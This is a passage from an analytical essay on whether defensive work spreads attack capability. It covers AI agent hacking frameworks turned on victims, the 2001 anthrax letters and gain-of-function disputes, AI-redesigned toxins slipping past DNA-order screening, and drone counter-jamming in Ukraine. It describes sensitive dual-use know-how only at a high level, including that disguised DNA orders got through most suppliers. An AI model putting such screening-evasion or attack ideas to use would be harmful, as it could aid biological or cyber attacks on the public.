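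A framework can help attackers as much as a new technique does by giving them more working hours, because skilled attackers are in short supply, as Murphy and Stone describe. Defenders have nothing equivalent yet to relieve their own shortage. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Sabin that firms that help victims of break-ins are at full capacity worldwide and that some are turning cases away.

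#### Noise

Defenders have an advantage because the agents try one thing after another and generate a great deal of suspicious traffic. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (2026), Dekel and Fakterman of Unit 42 report that the agents in several campaigns they tracked used standard tools and left distinct traces. This supports Nexus Decode's argument that public tools are easier to detect.

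How much alerts help depends on whether someone is watching them and how quickly that person can respond. A bank with staff on duty at night may see the alerts and cut off the intruder. A company that checks its alerts each morning will be too late to stop an intruder who finishes in three hours overnight. Hultquist makes a similar point about criminals, who may only need to steal something valuable before defenders stop them.

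Being easy to detect also matters less to an attacker who makes many attempts. Suppose a criminal group working by hand attempts two break-ins a week and succeeds in one. With a framework it attempts a hundred, and defenders stop 95 of those attempts because the agents are so conspicuous. The group now breaks into five organizations a week, and defenders would have to stop more than 99 percent of its attempts before it did worse than it had by hand. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why investigators can truthfully call the attacks easy to detect while the number of victims rises.

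Spies have more reason to avoid tools that are easy to detect, because a victim who notices the intrusion will throw the spies out and may learn who sent them. Groups with links to China have used ARTEX anyway, which suggests that either they were willing to lose some operations or many targets were not watching closely.

The advantage may also be temporary. The NCSC warns that future frameworks could prioritize stealth. Litvak hoped to detect attackers by the public code they reuse, writing detection rules for the patterns his tool had found. That works when many attackers use the same code. Italy's cybersecurity agency, quoted by The Hacker News, says agents have been writing malicious code during an attack to get past the defenses on a victim's computers. Newly written code may match no earlier sample, so defenders would have to recognize the attacker's behavior instead.

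### What defenders gained

ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI are meant to help people find weaknesses in their own systems, and they probably do. Cutler says many ARTEX installations belong to authorized testers. Сизов reports that ARTEX appeals to people who cannot get the most advanced security models from Anthropic or OpenAI, which restrict access to them. A free framework with an open model may therefore be the best that a small consultancy or a public hospital can get.

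No one in these accounts quantifies the benefit. "Many" testers could mean a third of the installations or nine tenths, and the number of installations doesn't show how many weaknesses the testers found or how many were then fixed. For Project Glasswing, Mosk could compare published flaws before and after the launch. Penetration tests seldom leave such a public record, because clients have good reason to keep the reports confidential. Attacks become public much more often. The companies that describe them also sell protection against them, so they have a reason to publicize attacks and little reason to publicize a rival's free testing tool. The public record therefore probably understates the benefit, by an unknown amount.

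Because ARTEX was public, security companies could take it apart, scan for it and advise their customers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), for example, gives guidance on limiting the damage from such intrusions. This work is useful once attackers use ARTEX, but it is a reason to have published ARTEX only to the extent that attackers would otherwise have used private frameworks that worked the same way. Some of them surely would have, given how easily the criminal in Google's case assembled one.

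Defenders also have more trouble using AI agents. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because automated defenses are not mature enough to rely on. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* argues that defenders can't use AI the way attackers can, though they can still do a lot with it. An attacker loses little if an agent makes a mistake or crashes a machine, but a hospital that lets an agent shut down accounts and servers may do itself as much harm as an intruder would. The gap is smallest in security testing, because a tester's agent does almost the same job as an attacker's and a person can review its findings before anyone changes anything.

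If so, the same frameworks could have prevented many of these attacks. The NCSC says that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen, and its examples are ordinary, such as a forgotten key or an unprotected connection between programs. An owner who had run ARTEX on their own network in August would probably have found the weaknesses that attackers found there in October. But an organization that has left a key exposed for years is unlikely to download a new testing framework within a month of its release, have someone who can interpret the results, and fix the weaknesses. Criminals have a stronger motive to try a new tool immediately, and they can try it on any network.

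## Have pathogens and know-how escaped from biodefense research?

Attackers began using published hacking tools within weeks, and investigators could count many of the copies. Biodefense has far fewer known cases of escape. Fewer people try to use its results, and someone who takes a trace of a bacterial culture may leave no sign. The most serious known case, the anthrax letters of 2001, predates most of today's biodefense program.

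### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators. Twenty-two people fell ill, and five died. The FBI concluded seven years later that the attacker was a scientist in the American biodefense program. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) sets out the case.

The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which scientists isolated in Texas in 1981 and sent to the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, the army's main biodefense laboratory. Nobody has recorded another natural outbreak of the strain, so the spores almost certainly descended from some laboratory's stock. By 2007 genetic tests had led the FBI to a single flask at the army laboratory. Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than 20 years, had kept the flask since 1997 and had sent small samples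 from it to two other American laboratories. Investigators looked into everyone with access to the flask or the samples and ruled out all but Ivins. He died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors had asked a grand jury to indict him, so no court ever tested the evidence.

The Department of Justice concluded that Ivins's motive came partly from his defensive work. His vaccine program was failing and he feared that the government would end it, but the letters revived it. If that is right, the attacker got his material, his skill and a reason to attack from biodefense work.

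At the FBI's request, a National Research Council committee then reviewed the laboratory work. In its *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), the committee agreed that the spores were the Ames strain and that nobody had genetically engineered them, but it thought the Department of Justice had overstated the link to the flask. The genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it, because some of the shared mutations could have arisen separately in another culture. The spores also could not have come straight from the flask, so if it was the source, somebody must have grown new ones from a sample.

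The committee found no scientific basis for judging how much skill the attacker needed, although the Department of Justice had argued that Ivins was among very few researchers in the country who could have carried out the attack. The committee took no view on his guilt and did not examine evidence other than the laboratory tests, such as his unexplained nights alone in the laboratory before each mailing. One committee member told reporters that the science was consistent with the FBI's conclusions but "not as definitive as stated", according to the Associated Press (2011).

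The evidence is therefore strong that the strain came from a laboratory and weaker that it came from this flask. The evidence that Ivins acted alone is circumstantial. The strain's origin matters most for proliferation. By 2001 laboratories around the world held Ames for research, and even if the FBI had the wrong man, the attacker almost certainly depended on somebody's research stock. Late in its work, the committee also heard about samples from an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax program. Tests of those samples for Ames DNA gave inconsistent results. If the group had the strain, it too must have got it, directly or indirectly, from a laboratory.

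Anthrax occurs in nature, so an outsider might have started from a different strain. But Ivins had no known interest in anthrax attacks apart from his work. If he was guilty, the letters are a very clear case of defensive research causing an attack that would not otherwise have happened.

### Money, laboratories and people since 2001

The letters helped to set off the surge in biodefense funding that Tucker criticized. GAO told Congress in 2007 that the number of U.S. laboratories at the highest level of containment had grown from five before 2001 to 15, including at least one that was still only planned. It also found that no federal agency was responsible for tracking the total or assessing the combined risk.

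Growth in the number of people is harder to establish, because the government only began to check each person's background after the letters. The *2024 FSAP Annual Report Infographic* from the Federal Select Agent Program, the office that regulates this work, reports 8,902 people with active clearances to work with listed pathogens and 18 who were refused. If Tucker's figure of more than 11,000 in 2004 measures the same thing, the number of people with clearances has fallen by about a fifth. The official count leaves out former clearance holders, who keep much of their skill.

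In 2024 laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses. One laboratory recovered its missing material, and the other eight reports turned out to be record-keeping errors. Laboratories also reported 273 possible releases, none of which led to illness or spread to the surrounding community. These figures are more reassuring about accidents than about theft, because an inventory check can reveal a missing vial but not a trace of culture that someone took and grew elsewhere. The FBI's account of the 2001 anthrax attacks describes roughly this kind of theft.

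In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that Dugway Proving Ground, an army site in Utah, had for about a decade been shipping live anthrax spores that its staff believed they had killed. Nearly 200 laboratories, many of them developing detection tests, had received the spores without knowing they were live. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, and as far as anyone knows attackers gained nothing, because the recipients were legitimate.

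No publicly known attack since 2001 has come from a registered American laboratory. If such attacks happened at random, once every seven years on average, there would still be about a 6 percent chance of seeing none in 20 years. The record is hard to reconcile with a higher rate, but it is consistent with that rate or any lower one, including one close to zero.

### Bird flu and horsepox

Researchers can also spread know-how by publishing it. Two episodes have dominated the debate, and in both the scientists said their work would help protect people.

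The first concerned H5N1, a bird flu virus that has killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spreads between people. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, tested whether it could gain the ability to spread through the air among mammals. They used ferrets, which catch flu much as people do, and each team found that a few genetic changes were enough. None of the ferrets that caught the altered viruses through the air died. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both projects as preparation for a pandemic.

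Defenders learned that an H5N1 pandemic was biologically plausible, which some experts had doubted, and got a list of mutations to look for in bird samples. Critics replied that the list would rarely help, because few countries sample birds thoroughly and the same mutation can have different effects in different strains. Everyone else learned that the experiments could be done and, from the full papers, roughly how. Judged by Shevlane and Dafoe's factors, the case for publishing was weak, since very few groups could have reached the result independently and no quick fix existed.

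In December 2011 a US advisory board asked the journals to print the conclusions without the details. Health officials then tried to set up a way to share the details only with people who needed them, but could not do so quickly. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favored full publication. The next month the advisory board read revised manuscripts and reversed its position, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full that year. Nobody is known to have misused them, though few people had the skill to try.

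The horsepox dispute was more about whether the work was necessary. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox that scientists think has died out in nature. In January 2018 Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans reported in the journal *PLOS ONE* that they had made the virus from DNA they ordered from a commercial supplier. Lederman's company, Tonix, paid for the work because it wanted a safer smallpox vaccine. Mice that received the synthetic virus survived a dose of a related virus that would otherwise have killed them.

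Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar at George Mason University, thought this justification weak because newer and safer smallpox vaccines already existed. He worried that the paper showed people how to recreate smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated by 1980. Evans answered that specialists already knew this was possible, since another team had assembled poliovirus from published data in 2002, and that governments needed convincing. The two disagreed mainly about what would have happened without the paper. If Evans was right, neither capable attackers nor well-informed defenders learned much from it, and its value was mostly as a warning to officials. The work did produce a vaccine, but defenders could have managed without it.

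US policy has changed several times since these disputes. The government paused funding for some experiments on flu and related viruses in 2014, resumed it under a review system in 2017, and in 2024 announced a broader policy on research that could make pathogens more dangerous. *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (Kuiken, 2024) said one option for Congress was to wait and see how agencies applied the new policy. But in May 2025, a day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an order that suspended federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research, at least until officials wrote a replacement.

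The same order directed officials to rewrite the government's standards for screening DNA purchases. The advocacy group ARI cited this instruction when it called for stronger controls. In mid-2026 researchers were still measuring screening software against the 2024 standards. Both the funding rules and the screening standards apply mainly to recipients of federal money, so they would not have covered the horsepox project, which a company paid for and a Canadian university carried out.

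### Why a published result is not yet a weapon

Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who study the history of weapons programs, think people worry too much about published results. Vogel's *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) draw on interviews with scientists, including former weapons scientists. Both researchers argue that much of what makes an experiment work is tacit knowledge, skill that people pick up by working beside someone who already has it.

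Vogel interviewed the scientists who assembled poliovirus in 2002. Experienced members of the laboratory often failed to make one ingredient properly, even with a published method, because it took such delicate handwork. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, when Soviet officials moved production of an anthrax weapon to a new plant in Kazakhstan, they had the written procedures but also had to transfer experienced staff, and the work took years. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and university-trained scientists but never produced a working biological weapon.

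This is a good argument against treating every risky paper as a blueprint, especially when the reader has no training. It also affects how to interpret the horsepox case. After Evans described the work to a World Health Organization committee, the committee reported that it had not required exceptional skill, money or time. But Evans's laboratory had worked on this family of viruses for decades, so outsiders may find the same work harder.

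The tacit-knowledge argument is much less reassuring about insiders. If skill spreads through people and hardly at all through documents, it is most likely to leave biodefense with the staff who were trained there. By the FBI's account, Ivins already had the tacit knowledge that Aum lacked. A government that wanted a bioweapons program could also hire such people, as Soviet managers did within their own system. The importance of tacit knowledge therefore strengthens the case for publishing, but also for being careful about how many people learn to handle the most dangerous agents.

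#### Does AI supply the missing skill?

A language model might provide some of the help that an experienced colleague would. In 2025 Götting and colleagues tested this indirectly with the *Virology Capabilities Test*, a set of practical questions about laboratory problems that textbooks seldom cover. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22 percent on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 percent. But carrying out an experiment from text alone is harder than answering questions about it.

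*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a more direct test, the largest and longest randomized trial of its kind. Novices attempted biological tasks in a real laboratory, some with AI models and some without. Those with the models were no more likely to complete the main sequence of tasks, but the models did help them get started and get further through the procedures. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some skills, such as keeping a sample free of contamination, are easier to learn by watching.

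That result supports Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, with reservations. Very few people in either group finished the main sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Getting further through a procedure also matters to someone with more time than the trial allowed. The models dated from mid-2025, and attackers can now use much newer ones. The trial is good evidence that AI had not by then removed the barrier for people with no training. It doesn't show how much a model helps someone with some training, such as a biology graduate who has never worked with pathogens. Such a person is a more likely attacker than a complete novice.

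### The toxin designs that passed screening

Defenders have also begun to use AI to look for new biological and chemical attacks. In an early exercise, published in 2022, Urbina and colleagues used software from the small company where they worked, which helped to find drugs partly by steering away from toxic molecules. For a Swiss conference on threats from new technology, they made it look for toxic molecules instead, and in under six hours it proposed about 40,000 candidates, including some known nerve agents. Nobody made any of them. Urbina and colleagues warned of the danger but did not offer a fix. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Khan and Thorat, 2026) cites the exercise as a misuse that neither the developers nor the users of such software had envisioned.

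A team led by Microsoft found a weakness that defenders could repair in the way DNA orders are screened. Many companies that make DNA to order first compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences. DNA encodes proteins, which are chains of amino acids that fold into shapes determined by their sequence. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, but chains with quite different sequences can fold into similar shapes. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether free AI design tools could rewrite a toxin so that it kept its shape but no longer resembled anything on the list.

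Wittmann generated thousands of variants of ricin, a plant toxin, on a computer. Two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, ran the variants through their screening software, which missed nearly all of them. Horvitz took the result to a workshop that October, where the biosecurity lead of the National Security Council advised against distributing the paper, according to The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at MIT. A White House official called the weakness the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, using the computer security term for a flaw that attackers could use before defenders know about it.

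#### The quiet repair

The team handled the flaw as software makers would, telling only the people who could fix it. Wittmann recalls in a Microsoft Research podcast that the major screening platforms had a patch within a week or two. But that patch dealt with ricin and might have failed on anything else. So the team widened the test to 72 proteins (62 legally controlled toxins and 10 viral proteins) and generated more than 70,000 variants. They predicted each variant's structure to estimate which were most likely to still work.

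Around July 2024 they described the weakness, and where to get the updated software, to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of more than 40 DNA companies and other organizations in ten countries. The public learned of the weakness from a preprint that December, and the full paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025.

Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, reports that before the repair one tool flagged about 23 percent of the variants and another flagged less than a quarter. Most of the vendors then upgraded, and average detection rose to 72 percent. The 28 percent still missed are less worrying because a variant that no longer folds properly is probably harmless. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, report that the patched tools caught 97 percent of the variants that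 were more likely to work. The remaining 3 percent could still matter to an attacker who can submit many designs, although each attempt risks drawing attention to the attacker.

The danger may have been smaller than the first result suggested. The team made none of the proteins, so it did not know which would have been toxic. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* later tested the approach in the laboratory with harmless proteins and found that the common design tools of early 2024 could not yet rewrite a protein reliably. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience said that "close to zero" people have tried to make malicious proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. On that evidence, the repair prevented few attacks in its first years. It also took few resources and was in place before the design tools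 improved.

#### Releasing the data in tiers

The repair took about two weeks, but the argument over what to publish lasted more than a year. Some experts the team consulted thought nobody could build defenses without the details, while others wanted to share nothing. When the team submitted a version without the sensitive parts, the reviewers at *Science* asked it to include more of them.

The team went through the material piece by piece and asked whether publishing each piece would make things easier for someone who wanted to do harm, given that the design tools were already free. This led them to publish more than the preprint had. They held back three sets of data, in rising order of concern:

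1. the rewritten protein sequences
2. the sequences together with a record of which ones the screening tools had caught
3. the complete software that produced them

The second set is more sensitive than the first because an attacker would learn from it which designs had got through. The third would save an attacker the work of assembling the tools.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, holds the restricted data. Researchers requesting access state their identity, employer and intended use, and a committee of experts reviews the request. Approved applicants sign an agreement not to pass the data on, and rejected applicants receive reasons they can dispute. As Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains, the arrangement allows material to be declassified once it is no longer dangerous and another organization to take over if IBBIS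 closes. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the arrangement indefinitely. Health officials looked for something similar in 2012 but had to choose between publishing the bird flu details and suppressing them.

Withholding the data can't have hindered attackers much, because the published paper still reveals that the weakness existed, and a skilled person could rebuild the method from free tools. Some DNA companies do not screen orders at all. An attacker who could buy from one of them would not need to disguise the order, so neither the paper nor the patch would make much difference. The study mattered most to companies that do screen, which got a better tool before the public heard of the problem. Khan and Thorat describe an experiment, which the FBI knew about, in which a team led by Kevin Esvelt of MIT disguised orders for dangerous sequences and received them from most of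 the suppliers it tried. The consortium replied that the system had worked as intended.

Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) have since tested how long the repair might last. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, they gave the patched tools a harder test, with only part of each design to screen. Two of the four tools held up without changes, and the other two improved with upgrades. They again restricted access to the data. They expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve, because it still depends on some resemblance to a known threat. A better screen would predict what a new protein does, but nobody has one ready for use yet.

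## Do jamming and counter-drone systems produce better drones?

The Microsoft team could choose how much to publish about its attack on DNA screening, but an army reveals its jammer, a transmitter that drowns out other radio signals, by switching it on. The other side sees its drones crash, works out why without needing a publication, a leak or a spy, and looks for a way around the jamming.

Attackers gain less from facing a jammer than from a leak. A stolen tool is itself a means of attack, while a jammer only shows them what they have to overcome, and they must still build a drone that can do so. Adaptation also differs from the security dilemma, because the enemy is reacting to a device that already works against it. By the counterfactual test, jamming adds to attackers' capability only if they would otherwise have built the better drone later or not at all. Both sides in a war attack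 and defend, so "defender" here means the side that the drones in question are attacking.

### Foil strips in the Second World War

Radar sends out radio waves and detects aircraft by their echoes. A strip of foil about half as long as the waves reflects them strongly, so a falling cloud of strips can hide real aircraft among false echoes. The British called the strips Window and the Germans called them Düppel.

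Both sides knew early in the war that foil strips could jam radar, and both held the technique back. Neither was sure the other knew about it, according to Science Museum Group's *Packet containing sheets of uncut radar-jamming foil ("window")*, and RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* adds that each feared the other would copy it. The Germans had been testing the strips since 1941, according to *Düppel considerations*, an account of the German side.

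In Britain, Sholto Douglas, the head of Fighter Command, objected to using the strips. According to The History Man at Large (2011), a history blog, he reasoned that the Germans would pick them up, quickly work out what they did, and drop their own over British cities. The War Cabinet agreed that the risk outweighed the benefit. Arthur Harris, whose bombers were flying over Germany without the strips, kept asking for them, and by the spring of 1943 he could argue that most German bombers were busy in Russia.

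The RAF first used Window over Hamburg on the night of July 24, 1943, when each of 791 bombers dropped one bundle a minute. TracesOfWar's *Now It Can Be Told* reproduces a magazine account in which German operators saw the equivalent of about 12,000 aircraft (791 × 15), assuming each bundle showed on their screens for 15 minutes. The RAF lost only 12 bombers that night.

After Window jammed their radar, the Germans soon found ways to fight without it. Ground observers plotted the main stream of bombers, and controllers broadcast its height and direction to large numbers of fighters, according to Harris's memoir, excerpted in Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips*. Some fighter pilots looked for bombers silhouetted against the fires and searchlights, a method called Wild Boar. Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After* quotes a German airman after one such fight: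 "Radar had nothing to do with our success that night". Engineers also modified the ground radars, and a newer night-fighter radar used longer waves, which the strips did not match. In March 1944 the RAF lost 95 of nearly 800 bombers in a single raid on Nuremberg.

On the question of copying, the case favors Harris. German bombers did drop foil over England that October, as Douglas had predicted, but the Germans had known how for two years and had too few bombers to do much with it. Holding foil back for years therefore kept nothing from the Germans, though the British could not be sure of that. Bomber crews flew many missions without foil, which would have saved some of them.

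Window, the foil strips that British bombers dropped to confuse German radar, gave its best protection for only a few months. The Germans replaced a rigid system, in which a radar guided each fighter, with looser tactics that sometimes shot down more bombers. Because Window protected attacking aircraft, the German adaptation improved the defense of German cities. Countermeasures can therefore lead either attackers or defenders to improve.

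### Radio jamming in Ukraine

In 2022 both armies in Ukraine relied heavily on civilian drones. Since then, the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which hobbyists originally built for racing, has become the most important type. The pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera and steers the drone into its target, where it explodes. The pilot can't steer an ordinary FPV drone without a radio link.

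By 2023 Russia had about one major electronic warfare system for every 10 kilometers of front, according to *Meatgrinder*, a report from the British defense research institute RUSI. Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. The Russian systems were designed mainly to defeat drones, though jamming did not cause every loss.

Hit rates for Ukrainian FPV drones fell. A Ukrainian official told Reuters in July 2024 that most FPV units were hitting 30 to 50 percent of their targets and new pilots as few as 10 percent, mainly because of jamming. The Christian Science Monitor, which carried the figures, doesn't give the earlier rate. *Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate* (Euromaidan Press, March 2025) reported that jamming brought down half or more of FPV drones before they reached the target.

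#### Changing frequency

The quickest way to counter a jammer is to change frequency, because a jammer covers only certain bands. In 2022, the American company Skydio's X2 drone failed against Russian jammers, which damaged the company's reputation. The X2 used fixed frequencies because the US military had specified it for places like Iraq and Afghanistan, where enemies did little jamming. Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine over the next two years, and the company's next model could resist jamming and fly without satellite navigation. CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes the case in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers.

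Switching drones to a new frequency can give the attacker a large advantage until the defender catches up. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026) describes a 2024 Russian operation near Pokrovsk in which hundreds of drone operators arrived with a frequency that Ukrainian jammers were not ready for. Russia took several villages before Ukraine adapted. Such gaps tend to close once the defender identifies the new band, and by late 2025 a Ukrainian trainer interviewed in *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) described a constant contest over them.

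#### Fiber-optic cable

In 2024, Russia began to use drones that trail a thin fiber-optic cable back to the pilot, so there is no radio link to jam. The cable adds weight and can snag, but both armies use it anyway. StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Attack Drones Outclass Russian Models* (2026) reported in April that 32 percent of Ukrainian and 24 percent of Russian drones used fiber-optic cable. *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (Vivdych, 2026) reported that by September these drones made up 70 percent of those used by the National Guard, up from about a fifth. The two reports cover different forces, so they don't show that the whole Ukrainian army doubled its share in five months.

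#### AI guidance for the final approach

The third answer is to let software fly the last part of the route. The pilot finds the target on the video feed and locks onto it, and a small computer on the drone then tracks the image and steers. Many Russian jammers protect a vehicle or position only out to 200 or 300 meters, so a drone that locks on from farther away can lose its signal within that range and still hit the target.

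AI guidance was rare in 2024. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine ordered that year, only 10,000, about half a percent, definitely used it. It reached FPV drones on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range strike drones in 2026, according to Trench Art, a newsletter on military technology. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Reuters, 2025) quotes a pilot on a strike against what appeared to be a tank 20 kilometers away: "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it".

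CSIS puts the success rate at 10 to 20 percent without AI guidance and 70 to 80 percent with it. It says that interviewees from several military organizations and companies agreed on these figures, though some of those companies sell the systems. A National Guard drone commander quoted by Euromaidan Press in 2025 had mixed results in field tests, and the article concluded that human pilots were still better. CSIS gives highly skilled operators a success rate of 30 to 50 percent, so the software may help a novice several times as much as an expert. Any hit on a tank counts as a success, including one where the armor is thick.

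#### Bombs and long-range drones

Jamming satellite navigation has led to a similar contest. Russia drops old bombs fitted with wings and a satellite receiver. The receiver's antenna combines signals from several elements so it can ignore those coming from a jammer's direction. As a rule, an antenna with n elements can shut out at most n − 1 jammers. Russia went from four elements to eight in 2024 and 12 in 2025, and is now mass-producing antennas with 16, according to Ukrainian intelligence. That raises the theoretical limit from three jammers to 15.

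Journalists at the Ukrainian site Texty.org.ua tried to measure the effect by counting craters in satellite images. If bombs fell at random, most would land in open fields, which make up most of the landscape. In an area the journalists examined in June 2025, 285 of 704 craters were outside fields, about 1.3 times as many as chance would produce. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the ratio was between nearly 2 and 3.5 in another area from May to July 2026. The journalists don't know what the Russians were aiming at, and the two areas may have differed in more than the bombs' accuracy. The ratio fell slightly between May and July, which they think may mean Ukrainian jammers are catching up.

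Some Russian long-range drones now depend less on satellite navigation because they can compare the ground below with stored images, in some cases taken from Google's maps, as Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*. Ukraine was already doing much the same. Its long-range drones have to cross a belt of Russian jamming about 60 kilometers wide, and some of them navigate by matching the ground below with satellite and terrain data.

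### Interceptors and the turn to jets

Besides jamming attack drones, Ukraine rams them or blows them up with small interceptor drones, which it scaled up in early 2026. Russia's main long-range weapon was the Geran-2, a slow, piston-engined drone that Iran designed as the Shahed-136. In May Russia launched nearly 7,500 drones, and Ukraine shot down up to 95 percent of them, according to Rushton (2026), *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*.

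Russia then turned to jet-powered versions that fly at up to 500 kilometers an hour. It launched about 350 of them in June and 1,500 in July (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, *A war of drones*, 2026), and the share of Russian drones that Ukraine stopped fell. The deputy commander of a Ukrainian army corps wrote that Ukraine had completely lost the initiative, according to *Russiske jetdrevne droner skaper store problemer for Ukraina* (Tu.no, 2026). Ukraine's missiles can still shoot the jets down. But the jets threaten to make its cheaper defenses ineffective, and Ukraine can't afford to do without those (Vivdych, *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*, 2026).

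By late September Ukraine was shooting down 55 percent of Russia's jet drones, and President Zelensky said that Russian documents showed a plan to spend heavily on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) puts the planned spending at $12 billion. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reports that interception was still improving a month later, despite interruptions to the satellite internet service Starlink.

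### Caused, or only hastened?

Each of these steps was not necessarily an effect of the one before, as the dates for the jets show. Russia was making 3,000 jet drones a month by August 2026, about two and a half years after it began testing them, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000*. The tests must therefore have begun around early 2024, but Ukraine's military did not start deploying piloted interceptors until August 2025 (The Lowdown Blog, 2026). The interceptors can't have given Russia the idea for the jets, though they very probably gave it the reason to move resources from piston-engine drones to jets in the summer of 2026.

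Most of the other improvements also existed before anyone needed them for cheap drones. Military radios have hopped between frequencies for decades, and Skydio's staff had warned that its X2 drone would be vulnerable without this ability. Cruise missiles were comparing the ground with stored images in the last century. In 2014, Skydio developed software that follows moving objects so that consumer drones could film athletes, and it later adapted the software for military use.

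AI guidance would have been attractive even without jamming, because jamming is only one of four causes of misses that CSIS lists. The others are pilot error, hills and buildings that block the radio signal, and moving targets. A rough calculation shows how much jamming added to the incentive. It assumes that a drone costs $400, a figure invented for illustration, and that a guidance module costs $100, the top of the range that one Ukrainian manufacturer gave CSIS. It also assumes a hit rate of 15 percent with jamming, 30 percent without it (since jamming stops about half of the drones) and 75 percent with AI guidance in either case.

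| | Cost per drone | Hit rate | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided, no jamming | $400 | 30% | $1,333 |
| Unguided, jamming | $400 | 15% | $2,667 |
| AI guidance | $500 | 75% | $667 |

The module saves about $670 per hit without jamming and $2,000 with it. On these numbers, an army would want the module even without jamming, and jamming hastened AI guidance by making it more valuable. It is hard to estimate by how many months, because the chips and software were also getting cheaper and better, and Ukraine's shortage of soldiers would have pushed it toward automation anyway.

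Fiber-optic control is the drone improvement that comes closest to being caused by jamming. Armies had steered missiles by wire since the Cold War, but few pilots would tie a drone to a cable if the radio worked. A cable also works where a hill blocks the radio signal, but that hardly explains why 70 percent of the National Guard's drones use one.

The antennas on Russian bombs are mixed evidence that jamming produces better weapons. Jam-resistant antennas are an established technology, but a bomb needs 16 antenna elements only if someone is jamming it. Russia's progress also depended on imports. In October 2026 Ukrainian intelligence listed 37 foreign components in the navigation modules, 28 of them American, which suggests that other countries could have slowed the adaptation with better export controls.

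### Interceptors, detectors and pilots

Interceptors can also spread attack capability because they are drones themselves, and anyone who can build a good one already has most of what a good attack drone requires. Ukrainian engineers based their interceptors on commercial hobby drones, and a typical one costs around $2,300. Some use AI for the final approach, as attack drones do. By June 2026, these had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones. One Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, plans to develop its module for attack drones into sentry drones that take off by themselves and destroy incoming FPV drones. The American company Perennial Autonomy makes both the Hornet attack drone and a counter-drone system called Merops, according to Janes, a defense publisher.

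In practice, technology has mostly moved from attack to defense. Ukraine ordered nearly 2 million drones in 2024, before it used interceptors at scale, and the parts come largely from the consumer market. A buyer who wanted an attack drone would have little reason to build one from an interceptor.

In 2026 Ukraine sent interceptors, and specialists to operate them, to the Persian Gulf, where Iranian drones were getting past American defenses and damaging US bases. Russia had first bought the same kinds of drone from Iran in 2022. The specialists transferred more knowledge than the hardware did, because they had spent years learning to find and chase Shaheds. The transfer did little to spread the means of attack, since the United States has its own attack drones. Iran saw what its drones have to outrun, but it could have learned that by watching the war in Ukraine.

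Exports to countries without a drone industry would matter more, because they would bring pilots and repair workshops as well as aircraft. Ukraine is also exporting attack technology more directly, which makes the worry about interceptors look small. In May 2026 it was offering Britain the AI that guides its strike drones over the final few hundred meters, as Litnarovych reported in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*.

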